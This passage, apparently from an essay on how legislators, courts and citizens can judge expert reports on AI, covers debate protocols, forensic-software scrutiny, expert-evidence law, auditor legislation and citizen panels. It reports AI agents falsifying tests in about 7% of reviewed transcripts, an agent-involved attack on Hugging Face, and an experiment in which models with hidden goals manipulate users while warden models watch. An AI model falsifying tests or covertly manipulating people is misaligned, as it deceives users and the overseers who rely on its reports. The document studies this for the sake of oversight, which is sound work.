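Barnes and Christiano think human experts are often justified in being 90% confident of a claim they could not prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. The experts' confidence may come from seeing many similar cases, or from concepts the layperson lacks. An experienced evaluator who distrusts a developer's safety argument could therefore be right and still lose a debate in front of a committee.

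Theorists have proposed several repairs. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a form of debate in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing power. The debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, although the judge reads only a small part of it. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument in that form can be too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

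*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two sides different jobs so that they don't have to write everything out. A *prover* breaks its claim into smaller ones. An *estimator* says how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a human can judge the last one.

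Suppose that one of ten smaller claims is false and neither side can identify it. The estimator gives each claim a one-in-ten chance of being false. Any claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1, and the prover gets very little reward for pointing this out. A prover therefore gains almost nothing from an argument with a flaw that neither it nor its opponent can find.

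The price is that some correct arguments lose too. To succeed, an argument has to be *stable*, which means that small doubts about its parts cannot add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

for some fairly small number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. By contrast, if an argument needs all of its 100 steps to be right, ρ is 100. One hidden mistake, equally likely to be anywhere, makes each step only 1% doubtful but makes the argument certain to fail.

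When no stable argument exists, the method rejects the claim. A regulator using it would seldom approve a dangerous model because of an obfuscated argument, but might block acceptable models that nobody could defend with a stable argument.

The theory is still changing. The July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability wrongly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a newer method and proves that no other method can do better on any given problem without further assumptions about how human judgements are structured. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should concentrate on learning, and treats the PSPACE result as a tempting but inadequate guide to what people can supervise.

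*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that a judge may need to inspect only a tiny part of a debate to reach the right decision. But the proofs generally assume that people answer the last, simplest questions correctly, so they cannot show whether a tired or prejudiced judge would do so.

### Testing software on behalf of the accused

American criminal courts already hear evidence from software that jurors cannot examine. *Probabilistic genotyping* programs, for example, compare how likely a mixed DNA sample would be if the defendant had contributed to it with how likely it would be if a random stranger had instead. In one 2016 case, two leading programs reached different conclusions about the same sample.

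In *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022) propose that the defence should choose how to test statistical software used as evidence. One of their two reasons for doubting the usual validation studies is who carries them out. A government review listed eight studies of a program called TrueAllele. The chief executive of the company that makes it co-wrote seven of them, and the eighth acknowledges help from him and two of his employees.

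The other reason would apply even to a fully independent reviewer. A study normally measures performance across a broad set of samples, which may be very different from the sample in a particular case. Suppose a program makes 9 mistakes on 900 simple mixtures and 30 mistakes on 100 complex ones. Its overall error rate is 3.9%, so a reviewer who accepts anything below 5% will pass it, even though a defendant whose case depends on a complex mixture faces an error rate of 30%.

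Under the proposal, the defence picks several groups of test samples that resemble the one in the case, for example in the number of contributors or the amount of DNA. It also picks the measure of performance, and the program passes only if it does acceptably well on every group. Prosecutors can ask the judge to exclude irrelevant tests under the rules of evidence. But Abebe and colleagues leave open what should happen when the two sides disagree about which tests are fair.

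They think that neutral oversight bodies remain essential but are badly placed for this work, because only the defence has a duty to look for weaknesses in the prosecution's evidence. This is plausible, although they do not compare how many faults each kind of review has found. The same reasoning applies to AI models. A neutral evaluator might report that a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, while an evaluator hired to oppose its release would search for the kind of request it does not refuse.

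Many defendants cannot mount this kind of challenge. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people who work in or with American public defence, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. Several said companies had refused to release information about their software, calling it a trade secret. One described non-disclosure agreements that, read strictly, would have stopped an expert from telling the court about a fault without the company's permission. In a TrueAllele case that Abebe and colleagues describe, the vendor at first offered to show its source code only on a read-only iPad, and the defence team could take notes only with pen and paper.

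Experts were hard to find as well. Many people who understood the software worked for the companies that sold it or for the government, and the few independent specialists had too much work. In one area, experts had to wait until the end of the case for the court to pay them. Lawyers were short of time too. Jin and Salehi cite a 2019 report that heavy caseloads in New Orleans had until recently left public defenders about seven minutes for each client with a minor charge.

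Even a successful challenge may leave the fault hidden. Several interviewees said that when they came close to examining a program properly, the prosecution or the company withdrew the evidence, or prosecutors offered a better plea deal. This helped the client, but the lawyers learned nothing they could use for the next one. The study includes no judges, prosecutors or software companies, who might describe these events differently. Still, a party that can withdraw whenever it is about to lose can keep its mistakes out of public view for a long time.

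In AI oversight, the imbalance could be greater. A developer can afford many specialists and owns the system under dispute, while members of the public who might suffer from a bad decision have no equivalent of a defence lawyer. Rival developers have the money and skill to find faults in each other's models, and sometimes a commercial reason to do so. But if they all want loose regulation, they are biased in the same direction on the question that matters most to a legislator, and in Krishna and Morgan's model a second expert biased in the same direction as the first adds nothing.

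Abebe and colleagues want governments to pay for technical staff in public defenders' offices, and judges to require companies to disclose their software under protective orders. A legislature that wanted a real contest over an AI model would probably also have to pay for an opponent and give it a right to examine the system.

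## The view that rules can secure trustworthy interpreters

A legislature that pays for an opposing evaluator still has to decide which evaluator to believe. Supporters of rules want the legislature to set the terms on which interpreters work before it receives any reports. If those terms are good, it can usually rely on the reports without judging their content.

This view depends on lay people being better at answering some questions than others. Few ministers can tell whether a test of a model's hacking ability was well designed, but any minister can find out whether the developer chose the tester or could withhold the fee. Unlike a committee that has to respond to one alarming report, a legislature can also spend months on a rule that will govern hundreds of reports, and can write it before anyone knows which company it will hurt.

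American judges have screened scientific experts for about a century. Over that time they have moved from asking what specialists think of a method to assessing the method themselves.

### What a judge asks before an expert testifies

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a murder defendant wanted the jury to hear the result of an early lie detector test based on blood pressure. The appeals court refused, holding that a method must be "sufficiently established to have gained general acceptance in the particular field". A judge who applies *Frye* decides only whether the relevant specialists think the method works. This keeps a sound new method out of court until the field accepts it. Some states, including New York and Illinois, still use a version of this test.

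The Supreme Court replaced it in federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. No published study of patients had found that the drug caused such defects. The families' experts relied instead on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of the published data. The Court told trial judges to decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and bears on the question in the case. It suggested that they consider:

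- whether anyone can test the technique, and has done so
- whether other specialists have reviewed it, usually through publication
- how often it gives wrong results
- whether there are standards for using it
- whether the relevant field generally accepts it

General acceptance thus became one consideration among several. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, worried that judges would have to become "amateur scientists".

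In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court told judges to assess an expert's methods, not the conclusions. *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) weakened that distinction. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed chemicals called PCBs. His experts cited a study in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with huge doses, but Joiner was an adult with much smaller exposure and a different kind of cancer. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. It also told appeals courts to overturn such rulings only when the trial judge has abused their discretion, so two judges can reach opposite decisions about the same expert and both decisions can stand.

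The expert in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) was an engineer who checked a burst tyre for four signs that the owner had misused it, and would blame a defect if fewer than two were present. The Court held that judges must screen technical experts as well as scientists. Judges may use whichever *Daubert* factors suit the subject, and should ask whether the witness has been as careful as experts in the field are in their ordinary work.

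Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the main requirements. The expert must have enough facts or data, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. Some judges had treated thin data or careless application as matters for the jury to weigh. A December 2023 amendment clarifies that the side offering the expert must first persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement, and that experts may not claim more than their methods support.

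The draft Rule 707 would extend these requirements to the output of machines, including AI systems, when a party offers it without an expert witness. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. Critics fear that the rule would encourage lawyers to leave out the human expert, whom the other side could have cross-examined. The federal judiciary published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Even if the Supreme Court adopts the rule and Congress lets it stand, it cannot take effect before December 2027.

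### Applying the *Daubert* factors to METR's 7%

Suppose someone sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and wanted METR to tell a jury that about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed contained small test falsifications.

The judge would first ask whether anyone had tested the count by repeating it, which another team could do only if OpenAI gave it the transcripts. Review by other specialists is similarly limited, because they can criticise METR's published account but cannot recount the falsifications from thirty verbatim excerpts.

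The error rate matters more than it may seem, because AI agents did much of the reading. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these readers catch 70% of real falsifications, that they also flag a share f of honest transcripts, and that nobody corrects their mistakes. If p is the true share of transcripts with falsifications, then

0.07 = 0.7p + f(1 − p)

If the AI readers wrongly flag 2% of honest transcripts, the true falsification rate, p, is about 7.4%, close to the reported figure. If they wrongly flag 5%, p is only 3.1%, and if they wrongly flag 7%, there may be no real falsifications. When a behaviour is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can account for most of the flags, so the judge should ask whether people checked the flagged transcripts.

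To assess standards, the judge would look for a written definition of a "small" falsification and some evidence that different readers applied it the same way. To show general acceptance, evaluators could tell the court that reading transcripts is normal practice. The judge would also have to ask whether evaluators accept counts made with this much help from AI models.

The judge could reasonably let METR testify that some agents falsified tests, because a few authentic excerpts are enough to show it. To admit the 7% figure, the judge would need evidence about false alarms. A claim that OpenAI's agents falsify 7% of their tests in general would probably fail under *Joiner*, since OpenAI chose the transcripts and nearly all came from a single week.

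A judge could get this far without reading any transcripts, which supports the view that lay people can screen experts. But the judge would have to understand why false alarms matter so much when falsification is rare. Someone without statistical training could easily miss this and admit a figure that means very little.

### Asking what the expert community believes

Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, thinks courts should stop asking judges and jurors to assess science. *The Consensus Rule*, published in 2022, proposes asking them what the relevant expert community believes instead. In a case about whether a drug causes birth defects, jurors would decide whether that community believes it does.

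Cheng's rule resembles *Frye*, but *Frye* concerns methods, and a witness who uses an accepted method may still reach a conclusion that hardly any colleagues share. Under Cheng's rule, jurors would have to follow the community's view of the conclusion itself. Expert witnesses would describe what their field thinks instead of giving their own opinions.

The consensus rule would remove much of the benefit of hiring an expert who disagrees with most of the field. If 97 of 100 specialists reject a claim, a party can now hire one of the other three, and the jury will see one expert on each side. Under the rule, the views of the other 96 who reject the claim would count too. Jurors could learn those views from surveys, review articles and statements by professional bodies, which are much easier to understand than the underlying research.

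But a community that decides what courts must believe also sets the standard for its own work. This rule would have favored the arson investigators Saks describes, because they agreed with one another about signs of arson that were worthless. How well the rule works therefore depends heavily on who belongs to the community.

Suppose that 90 of the 100 people who run an AI safety test think it can show that a model is safe, but only 80 of the 400 statisticians and security researchers who have also studied the test agree. Support is 90% among those who run the test and 34% among all 500 specialists. A lay judge who has to choose between these communities faces the novice/expert problem again.

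The judge can at least ask who has a stake in the answer. In *People v. Kelly* (1976), prosecutors wanted to use "voiceprints", charts of speech that supposedly identify a speaker. Their only witness on whether scientists accepted the technique was a police officer who had built a career on it. The California Supreme Court doubted that he could judge the matter impartially, and found the evidence of acceptance inadequate. An AI regulator could also give less weight to people who earn their living from a test, but the field is so small that it might have few others to ask.

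Cheng's rule also works better for general questions than for particular ones. Evaluators as a group may have a view on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. But they cannot have an informed view of a model that only two teams have examined, so the regulator would have to rely on those teams.

### Experts who belong to neither side

Other rules leave the scientific question with the judge or jury but weaken the tie between the expert and the party that pays. Rule 706 allows a federal judge to appoint an expert. The parties can question that expert and still call their own, and the judge decides whether to tell the jury that the court appointed the expert.

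One of the best-known examples comes from the litigation over silicone breast implants. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists from different fields to review the evidence that implants caused disease throughout the body. Two years later they reported that the evidence did not support the claim. Pointer had needed other advisers to suggest suitable scientists, so he first had to decide whose suggestions to trust. The plaintiffs also questioned the panel's neutrality, objecting that one of the four had financial dealings with a manufacturer, but Pointer refused to disqualify the scientist.

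England went further in its civil courts in 1999. A judge can order the two sides to share a *single joint expert*. If they cannot agree on one, the judge can choose from a list they have prepared or decide how else to select the expert. Each side may send the expert instructions, with a copy to the other side, and ask written questions about the report. Both sides are normally liable for the fee. Every expert in these courts, joint or not, has a duty to the court that overrides any duty to the client.

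If METR's investigators had been jointly appointed for the Hugging Face investigation, Hugging Face could also have instructed them. It might well have asked them to examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, a question that OpenAI's agreement with METR left out.

The drawback is that there may be nobody else who can notice the joint expert's mistakes. In *Daniels v Walker* (2000), the English Court of Appeal dealt with this by accepting that a party with a good reason to doubt the joint report may be allowed a second expert. But the party will often need specialist help to find that reason.

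Christopher Robertson, an American law professor, suggested another approach in *Blind Expertise* (2010). A lawyer would ask an intermediary to find a qualified expert, who would study the case without knowing which side was asking and so could not shade the opinion to please the client. The lawyer could then present a favourable opinion and tell the jury about the blinding, or keep an unfavourable one private.

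Blinding does not prevent a client from trying again. Suppose that only 20% of qualified experts would support a weak claim. A lawyer who could discard unwelcome opinions and consult up to five experts would have a 67% chance of finding a favourable one, since

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The blinding would then make a misleading opinion more persuasive, so the intermediary would also have to reveal how many experts the lawyer had tried.

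An evaluator who visits a company's offices knows whose model it is. But the visiting team could mix its transcripts with those from rival companies, remove the names, and pass them to other readers, who would have less opportunity to favour a particular developer. Those readers could still share the field's general outlook, and they would still see only what the companies had supplied.

### California's rules for AI auditors

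California was the first state to write detailed rules about who may interpret AI systems, in two bills that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks, while AB 1405 is mainly a registration law.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for these *independent verification organisations* by 1 January 2028. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must also have procedures for suspending an organisation for failings such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. A verification organisation may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

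From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without joining the registry. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator that measures a model's hacking ability for another purpose would apparently not have to register.

The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from assessing their own work and from seeking a job with the company during the audit. It also excludes people who worked for the company on the same subject in the previous 12 months. Both employment rules address gaps in the AI Evaluator Forum's own independence standard, if Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, is right that its check misses recent employment and pending job offers. An earlier draft of the bill also barred auditors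 from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature dropped that rule, so an auditor can accept a job there within days of finishing a favourable report.

AB 1405 also requires auditors to describe any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. This is a good rule for lay principals, who often have no other way to learn what an interpreter did not see. But the auditor must give the report only to the company. The law does not generally require anyone to publish it or send it to the state, although the agency can obtain information when it investigates a complaint.

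Neither law requires a company to hire an auditor, but Illinois has passed one that does. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed a law in July requiring annual independent audits of major developers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Illinois bill gave auditors access to all the material they reasonably needed, gave the state's attorney general access to the audit reports and made developers publish summaries. Together, the two states' laws cover most of what a lay principal would want, but neither state's laws cover all of it.

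The Senate Judiciary Committee considered a 2025 version of SB 813 in which the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would gain some protection from lawsuits. That protection would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but does not settle the case, so jurors will have to decide how much weight to give the audit.

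As late as July 2026, the bill would have created a seven-member state commission to write minimum standards and more demanding safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge auditing methods in fields as different as healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. The final law drops the commission and instead requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups bring in more knowledge, but they also give the companies a part in writing the rules for their own examiners.

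Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, sponsored the bill. Other supporters in July included the Omidyar Network, Oakland Privacy and the Alliance for Secure AI, which complained that no reliable standards existed for who is qualified to test advanced AI. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed the bill because Ohio and Connecticut were working on different schemes and developers could face conflicting requirements. The Business Software Alliance made a similar argument against both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills.

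A careful developer can benefit from rules that expose careless competitors, so OpenAI's support does not show that the laws are weak. OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. But a developer that may choose and pay its auditor and keep the report private gives up little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The centre's companion survey, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), identifies eight factors that outside assessment needs to be effective.

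Its example of a poor design is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools. The law seems to have covered too little to change what employers do. In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of the law, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers could largely decide for themselves whether their software fell under the law, so a missing report did not prove that the employer had broken it. Even excellent standards for auditors can achieve little if the audited party decides when the rule applies.

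### Rules for the auditors' auditors

Proposals for a whole country or industry are more ambitious. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine entire companies instead of testing one model at a time. This would include how companies protect their models from theft and how they use AI internally. Auditors would see confidential records and interview staff. They would reassess their findings after a new release or a serious incident, since a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days.

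The proposal includes four *AI Assurance Levels*, which indicate how much confidence outsiders should place in an audit. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they have more private information and look at the company more broadly. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

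These levels would help a minister who cannot assess an audit's methods. From "the model passed at level 1", the minister would learn that the conclusion depends largely on the developer's honesty, which they could easily miss in a long technical report. The minister would still have to trust whoever assigns the level.

For that reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. It would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. They also want standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors.

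Many of the people proposing these rules work for organisations that test AI models, including Chris Painter of METR and employees of Apollo Research. They know the work better than almost anyone, and the rules on waiting periods and accreditation would restrict their own organisations. But they might still be slow to see faults that all evaluators share, as communities that set their own standards often are.

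Payment remains the hardest term to fix. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Anthropic has suggested government money or a common fund. A common fund would prevent a developer that disliked a report from punishing its author by hiring someone else. Developers might still influence the fund collectively, so a legislature would have to decide who controls it.

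Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would keep the market but have the state oversee it. In their *regulatory markets*, described in papers from 2019 and 2023, the government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licences of those whose clients cause too much harm. The Omidyar Network's letter in support of SB 813 described a similar arrangement, in which the state sets outcomes and accredited experts check whether AI systems achieve them.

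This would suit lay principals well if they could see the outcomes. Legislators do not need to understand aircraft engineering to count crashes. Dangerous AI models may give them much less to count. Suppose a private regulator could earn an extra $10 million a year by being lenient, and would lose $100 million if the government withdrew its licence. Leniency pays unless it carries more than a 10% chance each year of losing the licence. If the lenient regulator wrongly clears one dangerous model a year, and that model has a one-in-twenty chance of causing visible harm, its expected loss is only

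0.05 × $100 million = $5 million

A government that watched only for accidents would not deter it. If the government also employed inspectors to reopen past assessments, and they raised the chance of losing the licence to 15%, the expected loss would be $15 million and being strict would be more profitable. But the government would then need inspectors who understand AI, and one purpose of the market was to avoid that need.

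Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues in his 2023 article *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that the people who oversee AI systems under the European Union's AI Act may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. He thinks institutions should plan for both problems, as democracies do with officials, and accepts that no single safeguard will make overseers trustworthy. He draws six principles from democratic government: officials justify their decisions, hold office for limited periods, decide collectively, have limited powers, answer to courts and other bodies, and work in the open.

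Under these principles, AI evaluators would give written reasons, hold appointments that expire and sit on panels drawn from several organisations. An evaluator could report that a model breaks into networks but could not decide whether to release the model. This limit would help with the problem of Guerrero's interested experts, because the minister would have to make the value judgement openly. Developers and members of the public could challenge a report before a court or tribunal, and the evidence would be public except where secrecy was necessary.

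Under Laux's approach, the lay principal does not need to know which evaluators are unreliable, because the safeguards apply to all of them. But applying them to honest evaluators is a drawback when expertise is scarce. METR's team corrected its mistake about "PHASEONE" only on its third visit to OpenAI. A rule that replaced investigators after two visits would have protected OpenAI's critics from a team that had grown too friendly with the company, but the new team might have repeated the mistake.

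## The view that lay people should rely less on specialists

Even under strict rules, a minister would learn about an AI system from someone else's account. Some people would rather bring the decision-maker closer to the evidence. They would give the decision to people who know the subject, let panels of citizens question the experts directly, or use an AI model as the interpreter.

### Juries and judges who know the subject

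In *Use Specialized Juries in AI Litigation*, Frazier (2023) proposed that American courts give the most complex AI lawsuits to juries of experts and professional peers. Frazier, a law professor, relies on a 1980 appeals court ruling in a large antitrust case about Japanese electronics. The court held that some cases are too complex for an ordinary jury to decide rationally, and that due process "guarantees a comprehending factfinder". It judged complexity by the size of the case, the difficulty of the concepts and how hard it was to separate the issues. Frazier expects many AI cases to meet all three criteria, but few other courts have followed the ruling.

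In 1394 a specialist jury of cooks and fishmongers tried a defendant accused of selling bad food. Since 1987, Delaware judges have been able to order a special jury in a complex civil case if one of the parties asks. Specialist juries are appealing because their members can assess some evidence without an expert witness. Cooks can tell when fish has gone off, and a jury of AI engineers could read some of the agents' transcripts for itself.

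The main objection is that such a jury no longer speaks for lay people. Frazier calls the concern warranted, but replies that the whole country may suffer if twelve citizens decide an AI case irrationally. However, jurors in a case like this also have to judge how much care a company owed the public, and engineers may see that differently from the people their products affect. Suppose that one in ten adults, but only one in fifty AI engineers, has lost work to an AI system. The chance that a jury of twelve includes at least one such person is

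1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72% for a random jury, and 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22% for a jury of engineers

Other proposals require less specialised knowledge or assign it to different people, such as judges. Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, describes a 1981 plan for juries of college graduates and proposes a federal court with expert judges for the hardest scientific cases. Thomson Reuters' *Law at the speed of innovation* warns that AI's breadth would make it difficult to decide which cases a special AI tribunal should hear. An expert judge is also one of Guerrero's interested experts, and has the power to decide the case.

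### Training and technical staff

Training would let the same lay people keep the decision. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* (Hans and Saks, 2018) describes an experiment in which mock jurors watched a trial about a product that might have caused lung disease. An expert presented either a well-designed study or one with a serious flaw. Untrained jurors could not tell the good study from the flawed one. Other jurors first had a brief lesson on how to show that one thing causes another: the cause comes first, the two vary together, and nothing else explains the link. These jurors judged the study more accurately, and their verdicts reflected this.

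The lesson was about causation in general and did not mention the case. A similar short lesson, such as one on false alarms, might therefore help a committee before it hears from AI evaluators.

Jonathan Koehler would test jurors after their training and dismiss those who did badly. Hans and Saks object that this could make juries less representative, a problem special juries also have. Judges attend science courses, some lasting six weeks, but Hans and Saks knew of no systematic test of whether these courses improve judges' understanding of their cases.

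Lay principals can also hire their own specialists. Brookings' *How to improve technical expertise for judges in AI-related litigation* recommends technical advisers for courts. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it cut the office's funding in 1995. Such specialists do not depend on fees from the developer, and legislators can tell them what to investigate. But lay people would still be relying on interpreters, some of whom may hope to work for an AI company later.

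### Kantrowitz's science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz suggested in 1967 that scientists should argue disputed facts in public before politicians decide what to do about them. A White House task force worked out the details in 1976:

1. The organisers choose a dispute that the government has to settle. Interested groups propose advocates for each side, and the court selects from them much as an agency selects contractors.
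2. Each advocate submits statements of fact. The judges remove any that contain a policy preference.
3. Each side says which of the other's statements it accepts, and these go into the final report.
4. The advocates argue about the remaining statements at a public hearing and cross-examine each other, while a referee keeps order.
5. The judges publish their opinion on each disputed statement, or say that the evidence cannot settle it.

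The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields with no connection to the dispute. Lay people would get a clearer account of the facts but would have no part in judging them. Critics feared that the court's findings would carry too much authority, and doubted that anyone could separate facts from values. Leaders of 28 scientific organisations endorsed testing the court, but the Carter administration had other priorities. An attempt to use it in a dispute over a Minnesota power line failed because the two sides never agreed to take part.

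In *The Science Court* (1993), Allan Mazur, who helped design the court, describes some smaller trials of it. He had refereed the early stages of one about possible harm from power lines in New York. The opposing scientists had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreements with each other. Mazur had one side write down its factual claims, sent them to the other side for criticism, and returned them for revision. Some of the disagreements disappeared once the claims were less extreme or more precise.

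In Mazur's experience, the few disagreements that survived this process could not be settled by anyone, usually for lack of data. He concluded that the court did not need judges, and that a referee could instead help the two sides produce a list of facts they agreed on and a shorter list of those they still disputed.

A minister with two conflicting reports on an AI model could ask the evaluators for the same two lists and use them without deciding who was right. The disputed items would show which further tests to order. But Mazur also found that the side winning the policy fight was reluctant to take part. A developer whose model is already on sale would often be the winning side, and it may also hold the missing data.

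### Citizens in place of scientist judges

The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk would keep Kantrowitz's adversarial hearing but replace the scientist judges with randomly selected citizens. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), Pamuk describes a hearing on a policy question with two clear sides, such as whether to have a strict or a looser lockdown. Scientists on each side would defend their position and question each other to bring out the uncertainties. The citizens would then recommend one of the two policies, based on both what they had heard and their political beliefs.

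Pamuk rejects the strict separation of facts from values. That position suits decisions about releasing AI models, which depend on both. An evaluator with strong preferences about a release would have to defend those preferences in front of people who may not share them.

The outcome would depend heavily on who chose the two policies and the scientists. If the choice is between releasing a model now and releasing it next month, the jurors cannot recommend keeping it off the market. They can also draw only on what researchers have already studied. Pamuk (2022), in *Politics and expertise*, gives the example of early Covid-19 models that counted deaths but left out the economic and social effects of the policies.

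A citizen panel could also choose what evaluators investigate. OpenAI's agreement with METR left out two questions, one about a broader pattern and one about the company's safeguards. A panel could have asked both without technical knowledge, but it would have needed a legal power to make OpenAI cooperate.

### What citizens' assemblies on AI have decided

A citizens' assembly has more freedom than Pamuk's jury, because its members can write their own proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that this Swiss university centre held over four days in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland; 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 of them were willing to attend. The organisers drew 40 participants by lot, weighting the draw to make the group resemble the population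 in age, sex, education and political views. But only about 2.5% of those invited had volunteered, and weighting cannot show what the others would have decided.

The participants spent most of the first day learning about AI and talking to two members of parliament. On the second day they questioned experts and began to list the issues that mattered to them. On the third they chose five issues and set objectives for each, and on the fourth they debated and approved 20 proposals. These lay people had the chance to set the agenda, and their requests included more specialist oversight. They asked for a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit whether AI users and providers follow good practice.

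The organisers also supplied most of the expertise. The main expert speaker, Marcel Salathé, worked for the EPFL AI Center and helped to run the event. The participants asked for long-term funding for AI research, naming EPFL as one possible recipient, and on average came to view AI more favourably. This does not show that anyone slanted the information. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and people may have good reasons to like a technology better once they know more about it. But newcomers can't easily notice what a speaker has left out, so their ratings are weak evidence of balance. An assembly could protect itself by hearing from critics the organisers did not pick.

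Ireland held a smaller exercise in late 2024, when 24 people met to discuss AI in healthcare. They called for strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). An Irish parliamentary committee now wants a national citizens' assembly, as Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI, has suggested that assemblies could review scientific reports on AI, in which case citizens would be checking the interpreters' work directly.

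The Swiss proposals are not binding, so the government can adopt the ones it likes and ignore the rest. Citizens would have meaningful control only if someone had to act on their decisions or at least explain publicly why not.

### An AI model as the adviser

Every legislator could have a patient AI adviser that reads far more than a human assistant. But the adviser might mislead the legislator, so researchers have tried adding a second model to monitor it.

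*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with 120 people. Each made four decisions while chatting with an AI model: which candidate to hire, whether to let a coding assistant into their files, which strategy to present to a company board and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, picked at random, the model had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate. Some participants also had a *warden*, a second model that read the conversation and could send them private advice. The warden could not block messages or see the first model's private reasoning, and unlike a debater in AI debate, it did not have to argue for the opposite answer.

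People made the manipulative model's target decision 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The effect was weakest for hiring, where a fall of 19 percentage points was not statistically significant. But when the first model was honest, people with a warden were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision. In the hiring task, for instance, the warden sometimes misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation.

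The warden therefore widened the gap between how often people rejected bad advice and how often they rejected good advice by

35.0 − 8.6 = 26.4 percentage points

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which a third AI model took the person's place. In these, the warden reduced manipulation from 34.7% to 12.3%, but it also reduced the honest model's success by 14.8 points, so the gap between the two rates widened by only about 7.5 points. Much of the apparent protection came from making the simulated person more suspicious in general.

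In the simulations, a warden no more capable than the model it was protecting reduced manipulation to 13.5%, almost as low as the 10.8% achieved by a warden as capable as the manipulator. An overseer may therefore not need an adviser as powerful as the system being examined.

But the experiment assumed that the warden was on the user's side. The researchers gave a hidden goal only to the other model, and told the warden to look for manipulation. A real overseer would not know whether the warden was loyal. In the test with people, both models came from Google's Gemini family. A regulator that used a developer's warden to check that developer's other models would be replacing its human interpreters with another product of the company it oversees. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, so many might have followed a disloyal one. METR faced a related problem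 when it used agents that ran largely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of an attack in which that model had taken part.

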